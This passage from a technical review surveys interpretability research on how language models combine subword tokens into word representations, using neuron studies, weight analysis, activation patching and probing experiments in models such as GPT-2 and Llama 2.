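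In the second study from 2024, Shai and colleagues compared the stream with the belief states of an ideal observer. One of their sources, Mess3, has three hidden states and emits three kinds of token. The observer's possible belief states about this source form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. Linear regression found this fractal in a two-dimensional part of the final layer's 64-dimensional stream. The fractal appeared gradually during training, and also on held-out data when they fitted the regression on only 20% of the inputs. When they shuffled which belief state was paired with which input, the pattern collapsed to a point, so the regression wasn't imposing the shape.

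In Mess3, differences between belief states closely match differences between next-token predictions, so keeping them in the final layer helps the model predict the next token. This probably explains why the final layer was enough to recover the belief states for Mess3 but not for the other source.

These findings conflict with a broad version of the minimal computation hypothesis, in which a model never represents anything beyond its current output, but not with a version that covers only what the next token requires at the end of the model. A model seems to represent more than its current output when the current token requires it, as in addition with the highest digit first, or when a later pass couldn't do the work as well. In addition with the lowest digit first, a later pass has all the information and layers it needs, but in the task with ten sines, it would have to compute all of them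 in a single layer.

Language contains both kinds of case. Once a model has written "st" and "rag", it can often work out "glers" from those tokens and the context, so it needn't have stored the whole spelling in advance. But the choice of word may depend on what comes later, as when a line of verse has to end in a rhyme. The training experiments therefore give no reason to expect a model to represent every word completely before writing its first token, but they are consistent with it doing so where that helps.

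### Models with a concept level built in

Some researchers have stopped relying on training to produce a concept level and have built one into the model. ConceptLM, by Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models*, has a token encoder, a module that works on "concepts", and a token decoder. It averages the encoder's vectors over each group of four tokens and calls the result a concept:

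c_m = (h_{4m−3} + h_{4m−2} + h_{4m−1} + h_{4m}) / 4

The concept module predicts the next such average from the preceding ones. To keep its predictions within a learned range, the model splits each concept vector into segments and gives each segment a codebook, a small set of reference vectors learned in training. The prediction for a segment is a weighted combination of its codebook entries. The model then adds the predicted concept to the token vectors, and the decoder predicts the next token. The training loss has three parts:

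L = L_token + L_concept + L_codebook

The first is the usual next-token loss, the second is the squared distance between the predicted and actual concepts, and the third keeps the codebooks close to the concepts that occur.

Liu and colleagues compared ConceptLM with ordinary GPT-2 models, GPT-2 models with two extra layers to match ConceptLM's size, and ContextLM, which also has a concept level but no separate loss for predicting the next concept. The table gives perplexity on OpenWebText, the source of the training data. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better.

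| Base size | GPT-2 | GPT-2 with extra layers | ContextLM | ConceptLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124M | 22.04 | 21.22 | 20.68 | 20.56 |
| 355M | 17.97 | 17.67 | 17.03 | 16.81 |
| 774M | 16.01 | 15.89 | 15.41 | 15.20 |
| 1.5B | 14.99 | 14.94 | 14.60 | 14.40 |

ConceptLM did best at every size, but ContextLM already had most of its advantage over the size-matched models. Among the largest Pythia models compared, with 410 million parameters, ContextLM was slightly ahead on the training distribution (8.67 against 8.70). The coarser middle level seems to help more than training the model to predict concepts. When the researchers added a concept level to an existing Llama model with 8 billion parameters and trained it further, it scored an average of 0.4 points higher on four benchmarks than a version without one.

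The *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (Intern-NCP Team, September 2026) describes a much larger model, with 8.9 billion parameters, trained on 5.73 trillion tokens. It has 16 encoder layers, 8 concept layers and 16 decoder layers, and it also groups tokens in fours. It reached the final loss of OLMo-3-7B, an ordinary model, after 51.3% of the training tokens. Its average benchmark score was 2.45 points higher than OLMo-3-7B's after the first training stage, but only 0.59 points higher after the second.

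OLMo-3-7B is smaller, however, with 32 layers to NCP-ArchPreview's 40. The team also ran fairer comparisons over the first 200 billion training tokens. NCP-ArchPreview clearly beat an ordinary model that used the same amount of computation. It approached but did not match the loss of an ordinary model with the same number of parameters, while using 85% as much computation because its concept layers process a quarter as many positions. The design therefore mostly improves efficiency. Removing parts of it showed that the concept module, the extra connections between layers and the concept loss each contributed to the gain.

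The Byte Latent Transformer has no tokenizer. As Liu and colleagues describe it, the model groups bytes into segments whose boundaries depend on the text, but it is still trained to predict the next byte. Its output units are smaller than tokens, while its middle layers work on those larger segments. Designers can evidently build a model whose middle layers process units of a different size from the ones it outputs.

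A built-in concept level could produce these gains because ordinary models lack one, because it saves computation, or because the additional loss trains the encoder to keep information about more distant text. We can't tell from benchmark scores and losses which explanation is right, so the gains don't show that ordinary models already work in the same three stages.

The "concepts" that two of the models predict are also not concepts in the sense of the common account. Both models put every four consecutive tokens in a group, so a boundary can fall inside a word, for example between "st" and "rag". One extra token near the start of a text shifts every later boundary, which could change the averages even if the meaning stays the same. The targets come from the model's own encoder, not from a dictionary or human labels. In the GPT-2 versions of ConceptLM, the concept module comes before the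 first layer, so the vectors it averages haven't passed through an attention layer and contain no information about their neighbours. These models show that processing text in larger units can be efficient, but those units needn't correspond to words or meanings.

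## Inspecting neurons and weights at both ends

The addition experiments showed that a model can write a correct answer without first representing all of it. Even so, language models may combine tokens into words and later split the words up again, an idea that came from looking at individual neurons in trained models. Elhage and colleagues described these neurons in a June 2022 study of softmax linear units (SoLU), an activation function they designed to make neurons easier to interpret.

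Until then, the researchers, who worked at Anthropic, had made almost no progress on neurons in the early layers of ordinary models. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. SoLU replaces the usual non-linear function in the MLP with

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

where x lists the inputs to all the neurons in a layer, and the multiplication is entry by entry. Large values suppress small ones, so (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A signal concentrated in one neuron, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), passes through almost unchanged, while (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to a quarter of its size. Training therefore favors giving a feature its own neuron.

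### Neurons that read and write words

In the early layers of models with 16 to 64 layers, Elhage and colleagues found neurons that fire on the last token of a word or phrase. One fires on "ing" when it follows "Trend". Others separate different uses of the same token. For example, one neuron fires on "die" in German, another in Dutch and a third in Afrikaans, and none of them fires on the English verb.

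Some late neurons do roughly the opposite. One in the last layer fires on "st" and raises the logit of "rag", which helps the model write st|rag|glers. Another fires on "n" and raises the logit of "app", as in n|app|ies. In the middle layers, the researchers found neurons for more abstract properties, including one that fires on a number only when it is a count of people. They based the three-stage account on examples like these and noted a "duality" between the early and late neurons.

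They had not searched systematically. They called their account preliminary and said they were not very confident in most of their theories about single neurons.

In a separate, more controlled part of the study, raters spent one to two minutes on each neuron, reading about 20 passages in which it fired strongly, without knowing which kind of model it came from. They marked a neuron as interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to 60% in models with up to 40 layers, but only from 33% to 42% in the 64-layer model.

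After publication, Elhage and colleagues became more pessimistic about this measure, because a neuron that responds to one thing when it fires strongly may respond to others when it fires weakly. SoLU models may even make this harder to notice. To restore performance, the researchers had added a normalization step after SoLU, which can enlarge the signals that SoLU suppressed. One researcher sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". After normalization, the neuron's weak activations were much more often unrelated to those words.

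### The two kinds of neuron as rules

We can write each kind of neuron as a rule with a condition and an effect, again using "stragglers".

| | Early neuron that reads a word | Late neuron that writes a word |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | The current token is "glers", and "st" and "rag" came before it | The current token is "st", and the model represents "stragglers" as the word to write |
| Effect | Adds a direction that represents the word | Raises the logit of "rag" |

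The represented word is the same in all three passes, so it can't determine by itself which token comes next. The writing rule must also depend on the current token, so it is not the reading rule run backwards.

A single neuron can combine the two conditions. Suppose it has a bias of −1.5 and receives 1 if the stream represents "stragglers" and another 1 if the current token is "st". Its total input is 0.5 when both conditions hold, −0.5 when only one does and −1.5 when neither does. If the activation function suppresses negative values, the neuron fires only when both hold.

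Writing the word also takes more rules than reading it. One reading neuron could recognize the whole word at its last token. Writing it takes one rule to produce "rag" after "st" and another to produce "glers" after "rag", and neither helps predict "st", which can follow almost any word.

The part of the writing rule about representing "stragglers" is an interpretation. Elhage and colleagues observed that the neuron fires on "st" and makes "rag" more likely as the next token. A neuron that did this after every "st" would only be storing a bigram statistic, without representing the word. The researchers suggested that neurons like this one act as extra vocabulary entries, available only when the preceding tokens meet certain conditions. The two explanations differ on whether the neuron should fire when "st" begins some other word.

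### Compound words spread over several neurons

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for early neurons of this type in the Pythia family of ordinary language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They chose 21 compounds, such as "social security" and "prime factors", whose two words mean something different together. They trained sparse probes, which can use only a few neurons, to distinguish each compound from pairs that shared just one of its words. Many individual neurons made this distinction almost perfectly.

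But on a wider range of text, the same neurons fired on many unrelated phrases. One neuron in Layer 1 of the smallest model responds to "prime factors". When the researchers collected its strongest activations over 10 billion tokens, 16 of the top 20 were on the "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe". Anyone who looked only at those 20 examples would not have learned that the neuron responds to "prime factors".

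A model can still identify a compound by combining several such neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that all respond to "social security" and to many other phrases. The sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other token combination they observed. If each neuron contributes 1 when it fires, "social security" scores 3, and a phrase that triggers only one of them scores 1. This works well for phrases because only one pair of tokens can end at each position, so the neurons never have to represent two pairs at once.

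The reading rule above is therefore probably too simple for ordinary models, where a small group of neurons may do what one neuron seemed to do in the SoLU models. The weights are further evidence of this. Neurons that each detect many different phrases should have large input weights and strongly negative biases, and Gurnee and colleagues found this combination mostly in the first quarter of the layers.

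These findings suggest what the neurons do, but they don't show that the model depends on them. Gurnee and colleagues also studied neurons that fire on French text, which appeared to play the same role in the 70-million-parameter and 6.9-billion-parameter models. Setting one such neuron to zero raised the loss on French by an average of 8% in the smaller model but only 0.2% in the larger one, so the larger model hardly depended on it. Testing whether later layers use the output of compound-word neurons likewise requires intervening on the early layers.

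### What the first attention layer's weights contain

Neurons that detect words rely on attention to bring them information about earlier tokens. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) investigates whether GPT-2's first attention layer provides this information, mainly by analyzing the model's weights rather than its behavior on text.

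In GPT-2, the input at position i is a token vector e_i plus a position vector p_i. Before the softmax, a head's score for how much position i should attend to position j is

s_ij = x_i W x_jᵀ + b x_jᵀ, where x_i = (e_i + p_i) / σ_i

W and b combine the head's weights and biases, and σ_i is the scale factor from normalization. Multiplying this out gives six terms. Apart from the scale factors, one of them, e_i W e_jᵀ / (σ_i σ_j), measures how much the current token raises the head's attention to a particular earlier token.

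Kamoda and colleagues fixed the current token and calculated this term for all 50,257 tokens that could precede it. With "iens" as the current token, "sap" scored highest in heads 4 and 7 (forming "sapiens"), and "Al" came second in head 7 (forming "Aliens"). For "tarian", head 4 gave a high score to "Liber". For "Jackson", head 7 gave high scores to "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael", so the same head seems to join both pieces of words and parts of names.

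The researchers compared the heads by measuring how well the term identified token pairs that are frequent in web text, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Head 7 scored highest, with 0.88. Head 1 scored 0.40 because it most favors earlier copies of the current token, which doesn't help to join "sap" and "iens". Frequent pairs also include ones like "of the", which don't form a word, so a high score shows an affinity between common neighbors, which isn't necessarily word-building.

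Two other terms depend on positions. One rises steadily towards the current position and the other rises and falls in waves, but together they concentrate attention on the nearest tokens. On real text, head 7 attended to nearby tokens much as these terms predicted. Head 1 did not, apparently because its tendency to attend to matching tokens outweighed the effect of position.

So the first layer has the components needed to attend from the end of a word back to its beginning. The analysis doesn't cover what the MLPs do with that information. Kamoda and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not find what would switch the mechanism off for single-token words, which don't need joining to a neighbor. The position terms are specific to models like GPT-2 that learn a vector for each position, and many newer models encode position in other ways.

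### Reading weights as lists of words

Neurons such as the one that counts people suggest that the middle layers work with abstract properties. Two 2022 studies made the strongest early case for the opposite view, that models compute in tokens at every layer, by translating the models' weights into tokens.

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) multiplied the fixed output vectors of MLP neurons by the unembedding matrix, which gives each neuron a score for every token. Ignoring normalization, these scores show how the neuron changes the logits directly, excluding its effects through later layers.

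The researchers took ten random neurons from each layer of GPT-2 and of WikiLM, a 16-layer model with a vocabulary of whole words. Graduate students looked at the 30 highest-scoring tokens for each neuron and noted any pattern that at least four of the tokens shared. One GPT-2 neuron, for example, had "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda" near the top. The table gives the share of top tokens that fitted a pattern. For neurons and whole MLP outputs, it leaves out patterns of punctuation and very common words.

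| Vectors translated | GPT-2 | WikiLM |
|---|---|---|
| Output vectors of single neurons | 36.7% | 55.1% |
| Random vectors | 16% | 22.7% |
| Whole MLP outputs | 11.8% | 19.7% |

The neurons were clearly more readable than random vectors, and Geva and colleagues found patterns at every depth. But in GPT-2 the share varied between layers from about 20% to 65%, and the lowest values were close to the random level. Whole MLP outputs, the sums of neuron outputs that later layers receive, were also much harder to read than single neurons. Geva and colleagues think their figures are too low because annotators who see only isolated tokens will miss some patterns.

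They also tested whether the labels predict what the neurons do. They chose ten neurons whose top tokens were words like "safe" and "thank", and fixed their activations at a high value while GPT-2 completed prompts that tend to produce toxic text. The share of toxic completions fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, while perplexity rose from 21.7 to 25.3. The labels evidently helped predict the neurons' effects. The test doesn't show whether GPT-2 normally relies on these neurons to avoid toxic language.

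Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, extended the approach to all the weights, including those of attention. Their argument uses a matrix E that turns a stream vector into token scores, and a matrix E′ that reverses this, so that EE′ is the identity. For any stream vector x and any weight vector k that reads from the stream,

x · k = (xE)(E′k)

The left side compares two vectors in the stream, and the right side compares two lists of token scores in the same way. The researchers concluded that one can view a transformer as operating implicitly in the space of its vocabulary.

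However, this equation is true of any vectors, including random ones, so it shows that we can express the computation in token scores, but not that tokens are its natural units. Whether they are depends on how readable the translated weights are, and Dar and colleagues mostly showed favorable examples. They picked attention heads by hand from the 384 in GPT-2 medium, and took their MLP examples from the roughly 5% of neurons whose input and output weights had the most similar top tokens. They also ignored normalization, and replaced E′ with the transpose of E because an exact inverse gave less representative lists of top tokens.

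Dar and colleagues made a more systematic comparison, using separately trained copies of BERT, a model that fills in missing words. When they compared the weights directly, the layers of two copies matched up at random, but after they translated the weights into token scores, each layer tended to match the same layer in the other copy. This shows that the translation preserves something real about the weights. The models don't have to compute in tokens for the layers to match, because describing each weight by its relation to the token vectors removes any difference in rotation between the two copies' streams, whatever the weight represents.

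Dar and colleagues also used the vocabulary to pass vectors from one GPT-2 model into the last layers of another, which they had trained to classify film reviews. Only 3 of 11 attempts did better than chance, reaching about 70% accuracy. We would expect more attempts to succeed if both models worked mainly in a shared vocabulary space. The researchers said that factors other than the vocabulary may be involved.

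### How alignment with the prediction changes with depth

A direction can be readable as words without helping to predict the next token. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) measured how closely each layer's output points towards the model's final prediction. He trained nine 12-layer models about the size of the smallest GPT-2, five of which trained successfully. He converted the output of every attention and MLP block into token scores and calculated the angle between those scores and the final logits. At 0 degrees the two patterns of scores are the same, and at 90 degrees they are unrelated.

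Attention outputs stayed between 75 and 96 degrees from the final logits in every layer. MLP outputs were at about 85 degrees through most of the model, then turned towards the prediction over the last four layers, reaching about 55 degrees. So most layers in these models add very little that points towards the next token.

The angles don't support Oskin's description of the middle layers as working in directions that the unembedding discards. With 50,257 token vectors in a 768-dimensional stream, almost any direction will change some logits. A neuron that raises the logits for "coffee" and "tea" can be nearly at right angles to the final logits because the next token is "the". Oskin's results are therefore compatible with those of Geva and colleagues, and he accepts that MLP outputs contain vocabulary content.

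He also tested whether this separation from the prediction matters. In trained models, he rotated the vectors that attention moves between positions by 10 degrees towards the output directions. This increased the loss 64 times as much as a random rotation of the same size. When each position kept its own rotated vector instead of mixing in others, the two rotations increased the loss by almost the same amount. Oskin infers that keeping these vectors away from the output directions stops attention from blending one position's prediction into another's. This can't directly explain the angles of the MLP outputs, because MLPs don't mix positions. He suggests that those angles arise because the MLPs read and add to the same content.

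Ordinary training leads to this separation, but good performance doesn't require it. Oskin trained 15 more models with a penalty that pushed every layer to point towards the final prediction. The six usable ones had middle layers that followed the prediction much more closely than those of the ordinary models, yet their average perplexity was nearly the same, at 19.5 compared with 19.2. However, their MLP and attention contributions largely cancelled out. On average, the MLPs added 9,103 to the logit of the predicted token and attention subtracted 8,113, whereas the MLPs in the ordinary models added only 255.

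## Interventions at the input end: how pieces of a word become one representation

Some neurons in early layers fire on the last token of a word, which suggests that the model assembles the word there. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) tested this with interventions, mostly in the 32-layer Llama 2-7B. Using pairs of words that differ in only one token let them separate attention's contribution from the MLP's.

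### Comparing a split word with its whole form

Llama 2's tokenizer has a single token for "poor", but a researcher can bypass the tokenizer and give the model the valid tokens po|or instead. The model's response to the single token then serves as a reference. Busigin and Pinter define canonicity as the cosine similarity between two stream vectors, one at the last piece of the split word and one at the single token:

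canonicity = cos(h_split, h_whole)

They measure it at Layer 30, the second-to-last layer, because the last layer reshapes the vector for next-token prediction.

Canonicity predicts behaviour fairly well. For the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, the model's top next-token prediction matched its prediction after the whole word 78% of the time, compared with 24% for the lowest fifth. For example, ad|vanced leads to continuations such as "technology", much like the whole word. After advance|d, the model predicts "raft" and "iet", apparently because it takes the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet". Similarly, the model treats sh|own like the whole word but not show|n, although a linguist would prefer the second split. These extreme cases show that the model can find it harder to recover a word split between morphemes than one split elsewhere.

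Canonicity treats the model's vector for the single token as the correct one. Busigin and Pinter acknowledge that a split word could lead to a different vector that works just as well, which the metric would count as a partial failure. Canonicity also can't be calculated for words that have no single token, such as st|rag|glers. These are the words that models have to assemble in normal use, so evidence about them has to come from other methods.

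### What attention and the MLP each contribute

Each pair in the main experiment contains one split that works and one that fails, with canonicity values at least 0.30 apart. The two words share their last token in about 6,400 pairs, such as po|or (0.91) and err|or (0.48), and their first token in about 6,250 others, such as fo|lder (0.94) and fo|od (0.51).

Busigin and Pinter copied the output of one component, at the last token, from the successful run into the failed one. They then measured how similar the failed run's vector at Layer 30 had become to the other word's single token, for example whether the run on err|or now resembled "poor". They report the result as the share of the gap that the patch closed:

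gap closed = (patched − failed) / (successful − failed)

In one set of runs, the similarity to the other word was 0.44 without a patch, 0.69 with the attention patch and 0.91 in the successful run. The attention patch therefore closed 53% of the gap (0.25 of 0.47).

| Output copied at the last token | Pairs with the same last token | Pairs with the same first token |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 attention | 53% | 1% |
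| Layer 1 MLP | at most 28% | 53% |

When the words share their last token, the vectors at that position start out identical, and only attention can introduce a difference. Patches before Layer 1 had no effect, so information about the first token arrives in Layer 1. When the words share their first token, attention brings in almost the same information in both runs, so copying its output changes almost nothing. The Layer 1 attention outputs in these pairs had an average cosine similarity of 0.95.

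The 53% for the MLP is harder to interpret because the last tokens of fo|lder and fo|od differ, so the copied MLP output might carry information about "lder" alone. In the other pairs, the last token was the same, but copying the Layer 2 MLP output still closed 28% of the gap, so what the MLP adds must also depend on the first token. Together, the results support the explanation that attention brings information about the earlier token and the MLP combines it with the current one.

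The patches also changed the model's predictions. The table shows how often the model's top next-token prediction matched its top prediction after the successful word's single token. As a control, the researchers copied the same component's output from an unrelated word.

| | Layer 1 attention, same last token | Layer 1 MLP, same first token |
|---|---|---|
| Failed split, no patch | 3.5% | 1.9% |
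| Patch from an unrelated word | 3.9% | 2.9% |
| Patch from the successful split | 27.6% | 26.8% |
| Successful split | 60.4% | 64.0% |

Patching one component's output at one layer therefore changes many predictions, but most still don't match. In another control, the same attention patch closed only 6.2% of the gap between ordinary two-word sequences such as "the cat" and "a cat", compared with 50.8% for split words on the same measure. Layer 1 attention also moves information between separate words, but its effect is much larger within a split word.

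Three of the layer's heads carry most of the signal. Copying the output of head 27 alone closed 17% of the gap, copying heads 24 and 28 together closed 7%, and copying all three closed 39%. The three heads' outputs align only slightly with the embedding of the whole word, with an average cosine similarity of 0.053. Two random vectors with this many dimensions would typically have a similarity of about 0.016, positive or negative, so the alignment is probably real, but attention clearly does not output the whole word's embedding.

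Removing the Layer 1 MLP's output at the last token lowered the canonicity of successful splits from 0.95 to 0.78. Removing the Layer 0 MLP's output lowered it by a similar amount, even though that layer has not yet received any useful information about the first token. The Layer 0 MLP may prepare each token separately for the next step. Removing any single MLP output after Layer 3 made almost no difference.

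### Longer words need more steps

To study longer words, Busigin and Pinter split single-token words into up to six pieces. They compared words that differ only in the first piece, such as ant|ic|ipa|tion and part|ic|ipa|tion. This time, they copied the whole stream vector at the last token, one layer at a time, and recorded the first layer at which the patch closed 80% of the gap. This was Layer 2 for two-token words, Layer 5 for three-token words and Layer 6 for six-token words. When three-token words differed in the middle token instead of the first, it was Layer 3. The layer therefore depends on how far the information has to travel as well as on the number of tokens.

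The tokens in between pass some of this information along. The researchers copied the vectors at the middle positions of a failed run into the successful one. The tokens at those positions were the same in both runs, so only information gathered from the first token could differ. Each middle position mattered for two or three layers, starting about one layer later for each position further along. Replacing the vectors at all middle positions at once lowered canonicity at the last token by up to 9% in three-token words and 21% in five-token words. These drops are modest, probably because the last position can also get information directly from the first token.

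### The same two stages in twelve models

Busigin and Pinter repeated the tests in twelve models from eight families and found both stages in all of them. The number of layers this process takes varied with how the model encodes position. Rotary encoding makes attention scores depend on the distance between two tokens, while learned absolute positions are vectors like GPT-2's. A third method, ALiBi, lowers attention scores in proportion to distance. They estimate that the process takes 1 to 5 layers in rotary models and 5 to 10 in those with learned absolute positions. The table gives the first layer at which copying the stream vector closed 80% of the gap.

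| Position encoding | Two tokens | Three tokens | Four tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary (6 models) | 1–3 | 2–5 | 5–6 |
| ALiBi (1 model) | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| Learned absolute (5 models) | 5–10 | 8–14 | 11–17 |

Size doesn't explain the split. Pythia 6.9B and OPT-6.7B both have 32 layers of the same width, but Pythia, which uses rotary encoding, reached 80% at Layer 3, while OPT reached it at Layer 10. The training data and tokenizer don't explain it either, since GPT-J and GPT-Neo share both and still fall on different sides of the split. However, nobody has trained two models that differ only in their encoding to check whether that is the cause.

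Busigin and Pinter suggest that a model with rotary position embeddings can attend to the previous token directly, while a model with learned ones must first determine which token that is. This is hard to reconcile with the weight analysis by Kamoda and colleagues, who found that GPT-2's first attention layer already favors nearby tokens and tokens that form words together. In the two larger GPT-2 models that Busigin and Pinter tested, the information in the stream after Layer 1 closed only 2.3% of the gap. So either the larger models differ from the one Kamoda and colleagues analyzed, or a general preference for nearby tokens is too imprecise to assemble a word in one step.

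If the early layers assemble the word, their vectors should reveal whether the assembly will succeed. Busigin and Pinter took the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity and the fifth with the lowest, and calculated the average stream vector of each group, μ_s for successes and μ_f for failures. Their probe scores a new vector by how far it lies along the direction between them:

d = (μ_s − μ_f) / ‖μ_s − μ_f‖

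At Layer 2 of Llama 2-7B, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.94 for isolated words and 0.97 for words in sentences. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a random success higher than a random failure, so guessing would give 0.5. A probe fitted on isolated words still reached 0.91 on different words in sentences. Across the twelve models, scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 for isolated words and from 0.86 to 0.99 for words in sentences.

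These scores would have been lower if the test had included the middle 60% of splits. The probe may also partly recognize unhelpful last tokens, such as the "d" in advance|d. The researchers put all of a word's splits in either the training set or the test set, but different words can end in the same token. The results are therefore good evidence that the probe can predict failures early, but weaker evidence that it detects the assembled word.

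### Reading the word back out

A word split into several tokens has no reference vector, but researchers can prompt the model to output the word. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) does this with Patchscopes, a method that copies an internal vector into another prompt so that the model generates text expressing the vector's content. The researchers took the vector at a word's last token and inserted it at X in "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)". They counted an attempt as a success if the model generated all of the word's tokens.

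When given vectors from its own Layers 5 to 7 as input, Llama 2-7B repeated 64% of naturally multi-token words, although it had never received such input during training. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that most words become readable after 3 to 5 layers, while some take up to 15. For 22.6% of the multi-token words, the model couldn't repeat the word from any layer's vector. They suggest that the model has no representation of these words. The vector may instead contain the word in a form that the model can't use as input, and the test can't distinguish between these two explanations.

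Kaplan and colleagues also artificially split single-token words, then applied a lens that finds the input embedding closest to a stream vector. For 93.2% of these words, the closest embedding in at least one layer was that of the whole word. The figure was 66% for words that the tokenizer split because of a typo, so the model often recovered the intended word from tokens that misspell it.

The lens worked best at around Layer 15, much later than Patchscopes or the patching experiments suggest. Patching shows when a vector contains enough information for later layers to produce the right result, whereas the lens works only once the vector resembles an input embedding. The model may be able to assemble the word without that resemblance.

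The model also distinguishes words from non-words. Kaplan and colleagues made non-words by shuffling the tokens of 10,000 real words while keeping typical beginnings and endings in place. A simple classifier based on the most similar vectors told the two groups apart with up to 89% accuracy from the last token, but only 61% from the second-to-last. If familiar combinations of tokens fully explained this, accuracy from the second-to-last token should have been higher.

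Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Defragmenting Language Models*, used Patchscopes to look for parts of words as well. In one example from Qwen3-30B-A3B, they split "Layla" into L|ay|la. They could read "Lay" at the second token in the first layer, and "Layla" at the last token in the fifth layer. They found the same gradual merging in several languages, including Gujarati. These results fit the evidence that middle positions relay information in longer words, and suggest that they may relay a partly assembled word. Mehta and colleagues did not test whether the model needs the intermediate "Lay" to reach "Layla".

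### Does the MLP look words up or put them together?

Kaplan and colleagues describe the MLP as retrieving the word from an internal lexicon stored in its weights, after attention has gathered the pieces at the last token. Their attention measurements agree well with the patching results. In Layers 1 and 2, the last token of a two-token word attends to the first token more strongly than a single-token word attends to its neighbour, and in most later layers it attends less strongly.

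They give two kinds of evidence for retrieval. In the experiment with typos, the lens found the intended word in the outputs of individual MLPs a few layers before finding it in the stream. They also split words such as "eating" into eat|ing and removed the MLP outputs that resembled the whole word. This affected only about 5% of layers, or one or two per word, but it cut the share of words that the lens could find in the stream from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number of random MLP outputs had little effect.

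This result is partly built into the method, because removing the parts of the stream that most resemble a word will make the stream resemble it less. A second experiment avoids this problem by measuring whether the model answers a question correctly. The researchers split country names into two tokens and asked the model for the capital. Accuracy was 88% with nothing removed, 74% after they removed random MLP outputs, and 41% after they removed those that resembled the country's name. The model evidently uses these outputs to answer the question.

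Busigin and Pinter reject retrieval, at least as a discrete lookup. They multiplied the Layer 1 MLP's output by a factor α between 0 and 4. Canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 at α = 0 to 0.95 at α = 1, then declined. They argue that a lookup would have produced a threshold or a step, and that the MLP must therefore combine the pieces continuously.

However, a retrieved vector would give the same kind of curve. Let x = (1, 0) be the stream without the MLP's output, let m = (0, 1) be a stored vector that the MLP has looked up, and let c = (1, 1) be the vector of the whole word. Then

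cos(x + αm, c) = (1 + α) / √(2(1 + α²))

This is about 0.71 at α = 0, 1 at α = 1, 0.95 at α = 2 and 0.86 at α = 4. It rises and falls smoothly even though the retrieval was all-or-nothing, because the experiment scales the MLP's output after it has been computed. A better test would gradually strengthen the signal from attention and check whether the MLP's output changes smoothly or jumps.

Other evidence counts more strongly against a strict lookup. A tokenizer that has a token for "poor" will almost never split the word into po|or during training, so the model has had little chance to store an entry for that pair of tokens. It still recovers many such words, and some misspelled ones. But the model can't calculate every word from the meanings of its pieces either. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example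 of pat|rolling, in which neither token has anything to do with patrols, so the weights must store the connection between the spelling and the meaning somewhere.

The two positions also differ less than they first appear to. Kaplan and colleagues call their lexicon "soft", meaning that the model combines several vectors to represent a word and may store the same word in more than one layer. Similarly, small groups of neurons jointly identify compounds such as "social security". The model seems to use stored knowledge about words, but there is no good reason so far to think that each word has its own entry.

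### What happens to the original tokens

If the last position comes to represent a whole word, it might no longer need a record of the individual tokens. Feucht and colleagues tested this in Llama 2-7B and Llama 3-8B. They trained linear probes on ordinary text to predict nearby tokens, including the current token and the three before it, from a stream vector. They then applied the probes to the vectors at the last tokens of multi-token words and names.

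At these positions, the probes became much less accurate in the early layers at identifying both the current and the previous tokens. In "Star Wars", for instance, the probe soon could not recover "Star", or even "Wars" itself, from the vector at "Wars". Feucht and colleagues call this token erasure. The drop was much weaker at the first and middle tokens of names. For single-token names, the probes could still identify the preceding token almost every time, which suggests that the loss depends on whether the earlier token belongs to the same unit.

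"Erasure" may be too strong a word. A linear probe trained mostly on other positions will fail if the model stores the same information differently at the ends of words. The Patchscopes results show that much of the information must survive, since the model could write out all the tokens of most words from a single vector. But it may do this using spellings learned in training, without any record of the input tokens.

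Feucht and colleagues also used the effect to list the units that a model treats as words. They scored each sequence of tokens by how far the probes' confidence fell between Layer 1 and Layer 9, adding to the score for falls on tokens inside the sequence and subtracting for falls on tokens outside it. In Llama 2-7B, this method recovered about 1,800 sequences from 500 Wikipedia articles, and 44.9% of them were multi-token words or names. In Llama 3-8B, it recovered about 900 sequences, and only 5% were multi-token words or names. Some of the others were plausible units, such as "gold medalists", but many were fragments. The method also missed nearly all the multi-token words in the articles. Erasure therefore seems to occur on average, but it does not reliably show whether a model treats a particular sequence as one unit.

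### Recovering words from single characters

The most extreme way to split a word is into its letters. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave three models questions from four multiple-choice benchmarks, split into single characters, and checked whether the usual tokens reappeared inside the model. A token counted as recovered if its input embedding was among the five that best matched the stream at any position. The table shows the ranges across the benchmarks at the layer where recovery was highest.

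| Model | Accuracy with normal tokens | Change with characters, in points | Tokens recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 80.7–96.8% | −3.5 to −7.8 | 95.7–96.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.3–95.6% | −2.3 to −9.1 | 51.1–55.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.9–88.6% | −30.8 to −35.8 | 55.9–71.2% |

Recovery was common, though longer tokens were generally harder to recover. But the recovery rate doesn't predict how much accuracy different models lose. Qwen recovered the fewest tokens yet lost little accuracy, far less than Llama. Yang and colleagues found a closer relationship within model families, where larger models recovered more tokens in the early layers and lost less accuracy.

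To test whether the models use the recovered words, they removed each word's direction from the stream at the positions of its letters. With w_t as the word's output vector, scaled to length 1, they replaced each stream vector h with

h − (h · w_t) w_t

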